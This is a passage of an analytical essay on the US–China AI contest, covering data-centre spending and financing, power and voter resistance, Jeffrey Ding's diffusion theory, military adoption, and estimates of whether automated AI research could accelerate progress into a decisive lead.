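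The American chip controls complicate this further. In September 2026 Alibaba planned to expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Two months later its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changing rules on computing power might lead the company to lower its long-term targets and total investment (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). If Alibaba cuts back because it can't get chips, the controls will have reduced its financial burden but also slowed its work, so a low Chinese figure isn't necessarily a sign of stamina.

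### The revenue that must repay it

Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Of the four largest spenders, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. The companies have increasingly turned to borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that those four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

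If companies spend $730 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and their investors want a return of 10% a year, the equipment has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. Equipment bought the following year has to bring in its own return on top of that.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic shares tumble after record $107 billion IPO*. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its revenue can't simply be added to the cloud companies' revenue, because Anthropic pays them for computing power and the sum would count the same customers' money twice. Optimists about AI can point to how fast these sales are growing, though pessimists can reply that the required return is growing too.

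Chinese companies face the same problem and have fewer paying customers. Alibaba's cloud business grew by 53% in the year to the third quarter, but its AI laboratory and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* attributes this to intense price competition between Chinese models and limited paid use of the leading chatbots. That leaves Chinese laboratories with less money for the next generation of models.

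### An investment that can pay for itself, or stop

This need for revenue is the main difference from the Soviet case. A data centre sells computing power, whereas a Soviet air-defence missile earned nothing. If the data centre's customers become more productive, the economy grows and the burden shrinks. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) predicts significant gains in productivity and growth, but says that not every AI investment will be profitable.

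Building data centres has so far added less to American growth than the amount spent would suggest. Goldman's chief economist said AI investment added "basically zero" to growth in 2025, since much of the money went on imported equipment (Tom's Hardware, *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*). That estimate leaves out any productivity gains the finished data centres may bring later, so it doesn't refute the White House. But some of the early benefit has gone to China. Calcalist (2026), an Israeli business newspaper, reports that AI-related exports added 1.1 percentage points to China's nominal growth in the first four months of 2026, and attributes part of this to American data centres.

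Private investors can also change their minds much faster than a Politburo. CSIS counts deep capital markets among the American strengths because they allow large and patient investment in data centres. Anthropic's first public share sale tested that patience in November 2026, raising a record $93.5 billion (Business Today's headline figure is higher). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell below their offer price of $83 five days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The wider American stock market was already in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) links investors' mood to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off quickly enough.

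A bad week for shares doesn't stop construction. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has committed to more than $1 trillion of future purchases and leases, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), and can't easily cancel them. JPMorgan expects worldwide AI capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then slow sharply and perhaps flatten by early 2028. A plateau would stop the burden from rising, but it would also complicate any American strategy that assumes the country can outspend China by a growing margin for decades.

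Such booms often end in overbuilding. American telecoms companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, and in 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre-optic lines were in use. Investors lost heavily, but the cables remained usable and later users got them cheaply. AI infrastructure is less durable. Its buildings and power connections last for decades, but the chips, which account for much of the cost, may be obsolete within a few years.

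A commentary in Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, argues that America risks a bubble while China risks spending too little and falling behind, because generative AI needs continuous investment and every query costs money to answer. On the Marathon view, a bubble is the more serious of the two risks for the United States, since a crash could discourage investors for years.

### Electricity, memory chips and researchers

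In the United States, even a well-funded company may wait years to connect a large data centre to the grid. Texas paused all new data-centre connections in 2026 during an energy audit, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, a piece by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy group More Perfect Union. Data centres already use 8% of the state's electricity. Late deliveries of computing capacity also led Microsoft to cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion.

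China has far more room to power new data centres. Much of the 540 gigawatts of generating capacity it added in 2025 was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity on average. Even if the new plants averaged only a fifth of their rated capacity, they would supply about 108 gigawatts, over five times what Alibaba hoped to have in data centres worldwide by 2032. China's lead reflects its long record of building. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, puts China's productive investment of all kinds at 31% of GDP in 2024, against 17% for the United States.

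Memory chips are a harder limit for China. In December 2024 the United States restricted the sale to China of high-bandwidth memory, which few companies make. Other buyers can still get the chips but pay more when they are scarce. Alibaba attributes part of the rise in its capital spending to more expensive chip components. That part of the increase buys no extra computing power, which is another reason not to judge the two countries' efforts by spending alone.

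Researchers' careers last longer than chips, and universities train new researchers every year. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) credits China with a "deep bench" of AI engineers. The United States has long attracted researchers from abroad, many of them Chinese. When a researcher moves from one rival to the other, one side loses a researcher and the other gains one, so the gap between them changes by two. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The next month China opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers.

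Neither policy is evidence of how many researchers have moved, and salaries and access to chips may matter more to them than visas. But an American government planning for a long contest would have little reason to make this source of strength more expensive. Companies can make a similar mistake when they cut staff to pay for machines. Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees as its capital spending rose, though it is unclear how many of them worked on AI.

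### What voters will accept

Marshall's "willingness" is easiest to see in the American elections of 3 November 2026, when dozens of towns and cities voted on restricting data centres. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) counts nearly 40 ballot measures in ten states, but Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that voters approved 44 restrictions. Both name only one victory for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

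In these local votes, 77% of voters chose restriction. But only 265,967 people voted, and towns are most likely to hold such votes where opponents have already organised. A national NBC News exit poll is better evidence. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% would oppose a new one in their own community. People can oppose a data centre near them and still want the country to have more elsewhere, so the poll measures resistance to sites better than resistance to AI.

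If only a few towns refuse data centres, companies can build in the next county. A refusal by Texas would be much more serious, since by August 2026 its data-centre industry was growing faster than Virginia's. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, has promised a statewide moratorium. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants Texas to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres. Ruddock (2026) says in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the exemption is approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion. A moratorium would stop construction whatever companies were prepared to pay, while ending the exemption would make them bear more of the cost and might make the public more tolerant of data centres.

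Many voters complain about their electricity bills. Even if a country can afford a national burden of 2%, people who live beside data centres can still find it unacceptable if their bills go up and the profits go to California. A government that wanted construction to continue for twenty years would need to make the companies pay for their own power lines or share the gains with the places that host the data centres. President Trump instead warned that communities that reject data centres would become "backwards and poor".

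### Do authoritarian states last longer?

China's leaders face no such ballots, which is one reason to think that authoritarian states do better in long contests. They can hold to a plan while elected governments change course. Some Cold War evidence supports this view. Marshall found that Soviet military activity had grown steadily in real terms since at least 1964, whereas American spending fell from 1969 to 1973. For decades, the Soviet Union also devoted a much larger share of its economy to defence than the United States did, and voters could not remove its leaders.

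But the American decline did not last, because the United States reversed its cuts and rebuilt. According to the CIA, Soviet defence cost 50% more than American defence in dollar terms in 1976, but only about 15% more in 1983. The cuts had come largely from the end of the Vietnam War, though an observer in 1976 could easily have taken them for a democracy's lack of stamina.

Soviet persistence was also partly a failure to change course. In diaries cited by Trachtenberg, the Communist Party official Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in the early 1970s that Brezhnev and other pragmatists sincerely wanted an accommodation with the West, but that a "multi-million-man army" of people who lived off the official ideology stood in their way. The leadership had known of the economic problem since the late 1960s but did not attempt radical reform until after 1985. Because officials set prices, even the leaders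 may not have known what their armed forces really cost. By contrast, American voters who reject a data centre alert their government to a problem early.

The Soviet collapse is still not a fair test of authoritarian government, because the Soviet Union was competing with a much richer coalition, and a democracy in the same position might have given up sooner. China also differs greatly from the Soviet Union. Its AI companies answer to shareholders as well as to the Communist Party, and The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba's shares fell by about 40% in 2026 as investors worried about weak demand and rising costs.

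The two systems would differ most if investors in both countries pulled back at once. Beijing could tell state banks and telecoms companies to keep building, which would be much harder for an American president. That would help China if its factories and offices had a use for the computing power. Otherwise, China would be repeating the Soviet habit of paying for things long after the reason for them had gone.

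## Diffusion: adoption across the economy and the armed forces

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use across an economy or an armed force. A data centre adds to a country's strength only if people put it to good use. Many who hold the Marathon view expect diffusion to decide the AI rivalry, and Jeffrey Ding gives the fullest argument for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

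### How an invention becomes national power

Ding distinguishes technologies like electric vehicles, a big industry whose only use is transport, from the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which changed most other industries and kept improving for decades. In Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, he suggests telling the two kinds apart by how much advances in one technology change the other. Advances in AI will change how companies make electric vehicles, but better electric vehicles will do little for AI.

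General-purpose technologies raise productivity slowly because their users have to change too. The first factory owners to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines, so they gained little. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory. Every industry had to work out its own version of this, and Ding says such changes have often taken four or five decades.

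A country that wants to adopt the technology faster needs many people who can adapt it to particular industries. Ding calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". A new engineering discipline turns the best practice of a few firms into standard methods that an ordinary engineer can learn. No great power can keep such a broad technology to itself, so rivals will differ mainly in how widely they use it. The country that uses it most widely has faster productivity growth for decades, becomes the leading economy, and can turn its wealth into military strength.

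Ding argues against the "leading sectors" explanation, in which a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. On that view, its government should fund elite research and stop inventions from leaking abroad, whereas Ding would rather it trained more ordinary engineers.

### The historical cases

Ding compares leading powers in three industrial revolutions.

| | What spread | Evidence for wider diffusion | Leading-sector explanation |
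|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against France and the Netherlands, First Industrial Revolution | Iron machinery and mechanisation | Higher average technical literacy; evening lectures at mechanics' institutes | British cotton textiles and great inventors |
| United States against Britain and Germany, about 1870–1914 | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | More mechanical engineers, many from land-grant universities | German leadership in chemicals, which should have put Germany ahead |
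| United States against Japan, late twentieth century | Computers | Higher rates of computer use; more universities training software engineers | Japanese leadership in consumer electronics and chip components, which should have put Japan ahead |

Between 1870 and 1914, the United States became the most productive large economy even though it was behind at the scientific frontier. Its best chemistry students were going to Germany for their doctorates.

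The Soviet Union is Ding's example of the opposite. It had many scientists and spent heavily on research. In an interview published as Schneider's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding cites a 1969 CIA report which found that the Soviet economy lacked fast ways of spreading new ideas. Planners who could order a Sputnik had no way to make every factory find good uses for computers. Weak diffusion may help explain why Soviet growth slowed even though the military burden, on the later CIA figures, was barely rising. Ding also traces the Soviet collapse to it, but the evidence on diffusion cannot establish that by itself.

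He is more careful about Britain. In a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he says he is trying to explain only how technology helped Britain to lead, if technology did drive its rise.

The Japanese case is the hardest to interpret. In Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, David Kang objects that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States however well it used computers. Ding answers that the challenge was real because Japan's economy reached 71% of the American one in the early 1990s and its income per person about 85%. Those figures show that Japan came close, but not that its use of computers kept it from overtaking the United States. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's stagnation.

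In the same reviews, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the more general objection that Ding does not say in advance exactly which institutions make diffusion succeed. If an analyst recognises good skill infrastructure only by the diffusion that followed, no evidence could count against the theory. Ding accepts that the institutions have varied, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but replies that they all made engineering skills more widespread. His book also tests the argument on computerisation in a larger group of countries, which partly guards against choosing convenient cases.

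Daniel Drezner asks how anyone can know which technology will turn out to be general-purpose. In 2003 an American official described the potential of nanotechnology in near-biblical terms, and hardly anyone talks about it now. Ding suggests looking at patent citations. Inventors in a much wider range of fields cite machine-learning patents than cite biotechnology patents. By 2026, Drezner's objection is weaker against applying the theory to AI, which people already use for tasks as different as programming and medical diagnosis. It is harder to say how fast AI will spread.

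### The "diffusion marathon"

Ding applies the theory to policy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI that will be over within a few years, when it should be preparing for what he calls a "diffusion marathon". Most of the paper sets out a national strategy for diffusion.

He had made several similar proposals to the Senate two years earlier. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he recommended more support for community colleges that train AI workers, and a network of applied technology centres and field advisers to help small businesses. He also wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, so that lawmakers would have steadier advice on Chinese technology. In the interview with Schneider, he adds that the government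 could give ordinary universities and small companies access to computing power.

The US government has since started something similar. Digital Watch's *National AI readiness initiative introduced in the US* describes a plan for up to 56 state and territorial hubs that would coordinate local adoption, each with up to $1 million a year for three years. The total is at most $56 million a year, about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together would spend on capital equipment in forty minutes at their planned rate for 2026.

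Advice on adopting AI costs much less than chips, but it is still in short supply. Participants quoted in the National Science Foundation's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* said that the United States already has libraries, community colleges, small-business centres and a farm advisory service that could spread AI. These institutions lack the staff and training to do it. The participants thought the best investment was in the people who work there, because each of them can help many users.

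### China's diffusion deficit

In his 2023 testimony, Ding argued that China was much better at inventing than at spreading inventions. To measure the difference, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion. For example, he counted research spending by a country's top three firms as innovation and links between universities and businesses as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

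| Average world ranking | Innovation | Diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 places |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 places |

The two countries were almost level on innovation. The United States had a diffusion deficit too, though less than half the size of China's.

In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. These figures are old, and China has changed a great deal since. In the same testimony Ding repeated his view that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months" and said he expected the American lead to endure. Rhodium Group estimates a much shorter lag.

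Ding's measure of skills also fits his theory badly. He counted universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. But conference papers are a sign of frontier research, and his main point is that frontier researchers matter less than ordinary engineers. His count would leave out a college that trained excellent technicians but published nothing.

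Counting courses instead has the opposite fault. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), published by the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, reports that more than 500 Chinese universities now offer AI degree tracks, some of them in the use of AI in medicine, law or farming. These courses could produce the people Ding has in mind, or they could be old courses with new names. Ding suspects that a centrally directed AI degree will suit local employers less well than courses universities design themselves, as he thinks happened with software engineering in Japan. The best test would be to look at what the graduates do at work.

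### The case that China leads in deployment

By 2026 other writers had adopted Ding's argument but reached the opposite conclusion about who was ahead. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite his book and claim that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI. They point to 18 fully automated port terminals, with another 27 under construction, and to DeepSeek's use in 260 hospitals. They also say that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* also says that China is probably spreading AI faster, because its companies compete on price and speed with models that are good enough.

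Ding looked for general capacity across the whole economy, while Klaassen and McDonald list impressive projects, most of them in places where the state or large manufacturers can organise adoption. Ding had already granted that China was very good at some large deployments, such as high-speed rail and mobile payments. He thinks China could end up like Japan, which had superb factories but a lagging service sector. Examples from ports and robotics cannot show whether that will happen. Evidence from Chinese accountants, shops and small suppliers would be more useful.

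Klaassen and McDonald use a broader measure for the West, writing that only 40% of firms in the United States and Europe had integrated AI into their work. They also cite an MIT report that found 95% of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit. They give no matching figures for China. Ding's account of electricity would also lead one to expect poor early returns, since firms tend to install a new technology before they reorganise around it. The 95% figure could therefore reflect either a failed technology or an early stage of a successful one.

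Their evidence on public attitudes is stronger. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. People who distrust a technology may refuse to use it at work, and American voters have already shown they will restrict data centres. But Chinese attitudes could change if AI takes people's jobs. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that about 320 million people in China work in the gig economy without labour protection or social welfare, and that underemployment is already a sensitive subject.

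### AI Plus

China's main programme for diffusion is AI Plus. In its August 2025 document on the programme, the State Council set a target for more than 70% of relevant users to adopt new "intelligent terminals" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) by 2027, rising to more than 90% by 2030. It also aims for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

Beijing also has economic reasons to promote AI adoption, apart from the rivalry. *The AI Plus initiative*, by the consultancy Trivium China, explains that China will have fewer resources in coming decades and needs to get more out of each. Because the country is ageing and can't add workers, it has to make the existing ones more productive.

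Beijing is still competing with the Americans at the frontier. Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, describes a strategy that combines frontier breakthroughs with use across the economy, and says the Communist Party treats the two as reinforcing each other. Better models make adoption more attractive, and paying users help to fund better models. A government with this strategy would seem to be making a long-term effort in its factories while racing for breakthroughs in its best laboratories.

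Progress towards the targets is hard to judge, partly because they are loosely defined. Intelligent terminals include phones, computers and cars with AI built in. China could come close to 70% as people replace their old phones, whether or not they use the new features for anything important. Microsoft's figure of about 15% for working-age Chinese measures something more demanding, so the gap between it and 70% doesn't show how far behind schedule China is. An increase in output per worker in the sectors that adopted AI would be better evidence of success, but it would take longer to appear.

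### Why the national figures don't match

Even within one country, a small change in survey wording can greatly change the measured rate of AI adoption. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked whether they used it to produce goods or services, and roughly 10% said they did. When it began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, the figure rose to roughly 18%, mostly because the question was broader.

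The choice of question affects forecasts as well. Ding suggests measuring diffusion from the year when 1% of firms in an early sector have adopted a technology to the year when half the firms in a typical sector have. In 2018, by his account, a Census survey found that fewer than 3% of American companies had tried machine learning. Suppose that adoption follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which

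$$\text{years from 1\% to 50\%}=\frac{\ln 99}{r},$$

where *r* is the yearly growth rate of the ratio of users to non-users. A rise from 3% to 18% in seven years gives an *r* of 0.28 and a total of about 16 years. A rise from 3% to 10% gives an *r* of 0.18 and about 25 years.

Neither result is very reliable. The 2018 survey asked a different question from the others, and a national average is not the same as a typical sector. The calculations also assume that future AI will spread no faster than AI has over the past seven years. Still, they suggest that AI adoption is faster than the adoption of electricity was, but takes much longer than the release of a new model. They also count a firm as an adopter if one employee uses a chatbot to write advertisements. Such use is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than redesigning the factory.

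Comparing adoption across countries is harder still. Surveys of organisations and surveys of individuals have shown different countries in the lead. Large firms adopt AI sooner than small ones, so a survey with more large firms will show higher adoption. Definitions of AI also differ, and some lists of Chinese successes include ordinary factory automation.

Robots are a good example because they are easy to count. CSIS counts about five times as many in China's factories as in those of the United States. Klaassen and McDonald say that China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robots per worker, but they also put manufacturing employment at 105 million in China and 13 million in the United States. Dividing CSIS's count by those numbers gives 193 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China and 303 in the United States. The ranking depends on which workers an analyst includes, so there are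 credible figures that put either country ahead.

### Armed forces

Ding warned the Senate that his argument applies less to military power than to economic growth. An armed force can gain from being first with a weapon. But he added that fielding an advanced system is different from getting every branch and unit of a military to use it. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies transform armed forces broadly but late, and favour those with a strong civilian industry behind them.

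Marshall's Office of Net Assessment had come to a related view in the early 1990s. Soviet officers had been writing about a "military-technical revolution", in which sensors, computers and accurate long-range weapons would let an army find and destroy targets far behind the front. In 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, then an army officer on Marshall's staff, assessed the idea and concluded that new technology was only the first step. An armed force also had to build it into weapons and equipment, find new ways of fighting with them, and reorganise to suit. In a 1993 memo Marshall wrote that the main competition was intellectual rather than technological, a search for the best concepts and organisations.

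The tank was a favourite example of a technology that rivals shared but used differently. Britain used tanks first, in 1916, and in May 1940 the French and British together had more of them than Germany. But the French spread many of theirs among the infantry, while Germany put its tanks into armoured divisions with their own infantry and artillery, gave them radios, and supported them from the air. Germany defeated France in six weeks.

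The atomic bomb is a counterexample, because being first mattered enormously and the United States needed only a few bombers and trained crews to use it in 1945. Some uses of AI may be more like the bomb than the tank. A small group of specialists with the best model could find flaws in an enemy's software without retraining the rest of the armed forces, so diffusion matters less in cyber operations than in logistics or infantry combat.

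Adopting AI required new habits in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Starting in 2020, the corps tested the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find and track targets, in a series of live exercises. Soldiers reported problems and the developers changed the software, often during the same exercise. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who studied the effort in 2024, reported that a targeting team of about 20 people could match the work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

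Not all of the hundredfold improvement is due to AI. Communications and ordinary software had also improved over the twenty years, and an exercise is easier than a war. The corps was also only one part of the army, and its commanders were willing to experiment. Krepinevich asks whether other units will change how they work or just receive the software. China faces the same question with less recent combat experience, as it has not fought a major war since 1979. Exercises can make up for some of this if officers are free to report that a new system doesn't work.

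### What if AI spreads itself?

Unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent might be able to study a company's records, write the software it needs, train its staff and take over some of their jobs. If so, AI could do much of the work that made earlier technologies slow to spread, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide. Wei and Solingen raised a similar possibility with Ding in 2025, asking whether AI's replacement of workers could make its own replication the main driver of diffusion. His published reply addresses their questions about institutions but not this one.

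Teddy Collins, a former White House technology official, suggested to Ding that software needs only a few experts because it costs almost nothing to copy. Ding admitted that his estimate of several decades for diffusion might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world", but said that in the studies he knew, diffusion times had shortened only slightly and still ran to decades. He told the Economic Innovation Group that even if AI systems improve themselves, people will have to deploy and monitor them, and firms will have to reorganise.

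It helps to separate the parts of adoption that AI can speed up from those it can't. If a process normally takes *T* years, and AI does a share *a* of it *s* times as fast, the new time is

$$T'=T\left(\frac{a}{s}+1-a\right).$$

If adoption would otherwise take 30 years and AI speeds up half of the process tenfold, the total falls to 16.5 years. Even infinitely fast AI could not get it below 15. If AI can speed up nine tenths of the process tenfold, the total falls to 5.7 years. The dispute is therefore mostly about *a*, the share of the process that AI can speed up, and better AI will not shorten adoption much unless it also increases that share.

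Ding in effect replies that *a* is small. Good historical evidence supports this. Schneider quotes the historian Elting Morison on the ironmakers of 1857, who had everything they needed to switch to steel but hesitated because the change threatened their skills, habits and place in the trade. An AI agent can write a new hospital procedure in a minute, but it can't make the doctors accept the procedure or decide who is liable when it goes wrong.

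But AI can spread even if old firms don't adopt it, provided new ones can take their customers. A start-up that builds its business around AI has no old procedures to replace and few employees to retrain. Ding himself notes that some scholars think countries without established institutions have a latecomer's advantage, and the same could be true of companies. This is the best reason to think *a* could become large. The argument applies most to industries such as software and advertising, which newcomers can enter easily. Hospitals, schools, power grids and armies are much harder to replace, and they make up a large part of what a state needs in a long rivalry.

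Ding's theory is more vulnerable on skills than on timing. If AI agents can do the work of the ordinary engineers who spread earlier technologies, the American lead in training such engineers will matter less than cheap access to capable models and enough computing power to run them. Ding accepts that workers may need different skills, including the ability to communicate well with AI systems. That would be a modest change if people still had to direct the agents in every office, but a fundamental one if they did not. In the second case, a country with a better model might also spread it faster, and the race to invent would be much harder to distinguish from the race to adopt.

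## Whether AI rivalry has a finish line

If AI agents can do much of the work of spreading AI, a country that leads in models may soon lead in using them as well. On the Sprint view the advantage goes further, because at some level of capability the lead becomes decisive. The argument for such a threshold has five steps:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. Better systems do that research faster, so progress accelerates.
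3. As progress accelerates, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability.
4. The large lead gives its holder military or economic dominance.
5. The dominance lasts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the conclusion in 2024: superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this line in *Against racing to AGI* as the essence of the view they oppose. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI. Graylin finds the same reasoning behind Washington's AI strategy in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society.

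In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic makes the most detailed current case for the first four steps. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is large and still growing. When American laboratories release a model as big an advance as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The lead then spreads to semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, because AI speeds up research in all of them. Anthropic doesn't argue for the last step, since it expects the contest to continue.

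Someone who gave each of the five steps an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. But a country could also gain a large lead in other ways, such as by having far more chips, even if AI never learned to improve itself.

### How much AI research is automated

In September 2026 a group of academics and laboratory researchers reviewed the evidence on automated research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The lead author was Alan Chan of the research centre GovAI, and his co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research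 and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The spread of a technology often follows an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, a rise from 1% to 26% in five months leads to about 92% after another five. That projection is probably too fast, because AI likely took over the easiest work first. The figures also come from a company that sells the systems in question.

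Other evidence also suggests the trend is real. In 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and today's best systems can do tasks that take hours or days. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, and systems that do well on benchmarks don't always speed up real work.

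Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary with the measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company's report on Mythos Preview gives a self-reported productivity gain of roughly four times. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The figures come from different groups of people, but the largest is for lines of code, which are easy to count and a poor measure of research.

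Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Some forecasters expect faster change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The "after all" suggests how much such forecasts shift. Ding complains in ChinAI that AGI has supposedly been two years away ever since he entered the field in 2017. He notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas a later paper from Amodei's company points to 2028.

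A slipping date is a good reason to distrust the next date, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is still moving toward the predicted outcome. By late 2026 AI research was partly automated, at least in the leading laboratories, though full automation was still a forecast.

### When improvement feeds on itself

Even full automation of research would not guarantee that progress accelerates, because new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software increases research effort, since the same chips can run more and better automated researchers. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between these two effects with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, the same time if *r* is 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

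They cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean this kind of acceleration, which compresses years of advances into months or less.

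Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition amounts to

$$r\times g\times 6.5>1,$$

where *g* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point on the index. The 6.5 comes from data on how scores rise with computing power, and it means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only when those 4.5 points roughly double research productivity. That requires a gain of about 15% per point, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues give.

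They put the actual gain at around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about 1.5 times as productive. AI was therefore speeding up AI research in 2026, but too weakly for the acceleration to continue without more chips or people. They say the gain has been rising lately and do not rule out that it will soon reach the required level.

The result depends heavily on *r*, which an analyst can estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One estimate is that overall efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, and another is that it grows tenfold. The second rate is almost twice the first in logarithms, which makes *r* almost twice as high. With an *r* of 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the required gain falls to about 8% per point, and progress would already have passed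 the threshold for sustaining itself. The two papers may not measure research effort in the same way, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation back-of-the-envelope. Even so, it is uncomfortable that the answer changes within the range of published estimates.

Both papers list ways the loop could stall. Researchers test new ideas by running experiments, and one estimate is that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the models, though it might if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Nobody outside the laboratories knows which is true, and the laboratories publish hardly any of the figures that would settle it.

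Time is another limit, since a frontier training run can take three months or more. Laboratories can improve a finished model several times over without retraining it from scratch, but it is unclear how much they can gain this way.

The speed of progress in 2026 also doesn't show whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplifying progress can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Larger budgets, among other things, can also produce rapid progress without self-amplification. And the rising difficulty of research can later end a period of self-amplification.

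### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose that a follower is always *L* months behind and that capability doubles every *d* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

$$\text{gap}=2^{L/d}.$$

| Follower's lag | Capability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| Four months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| Twelve months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

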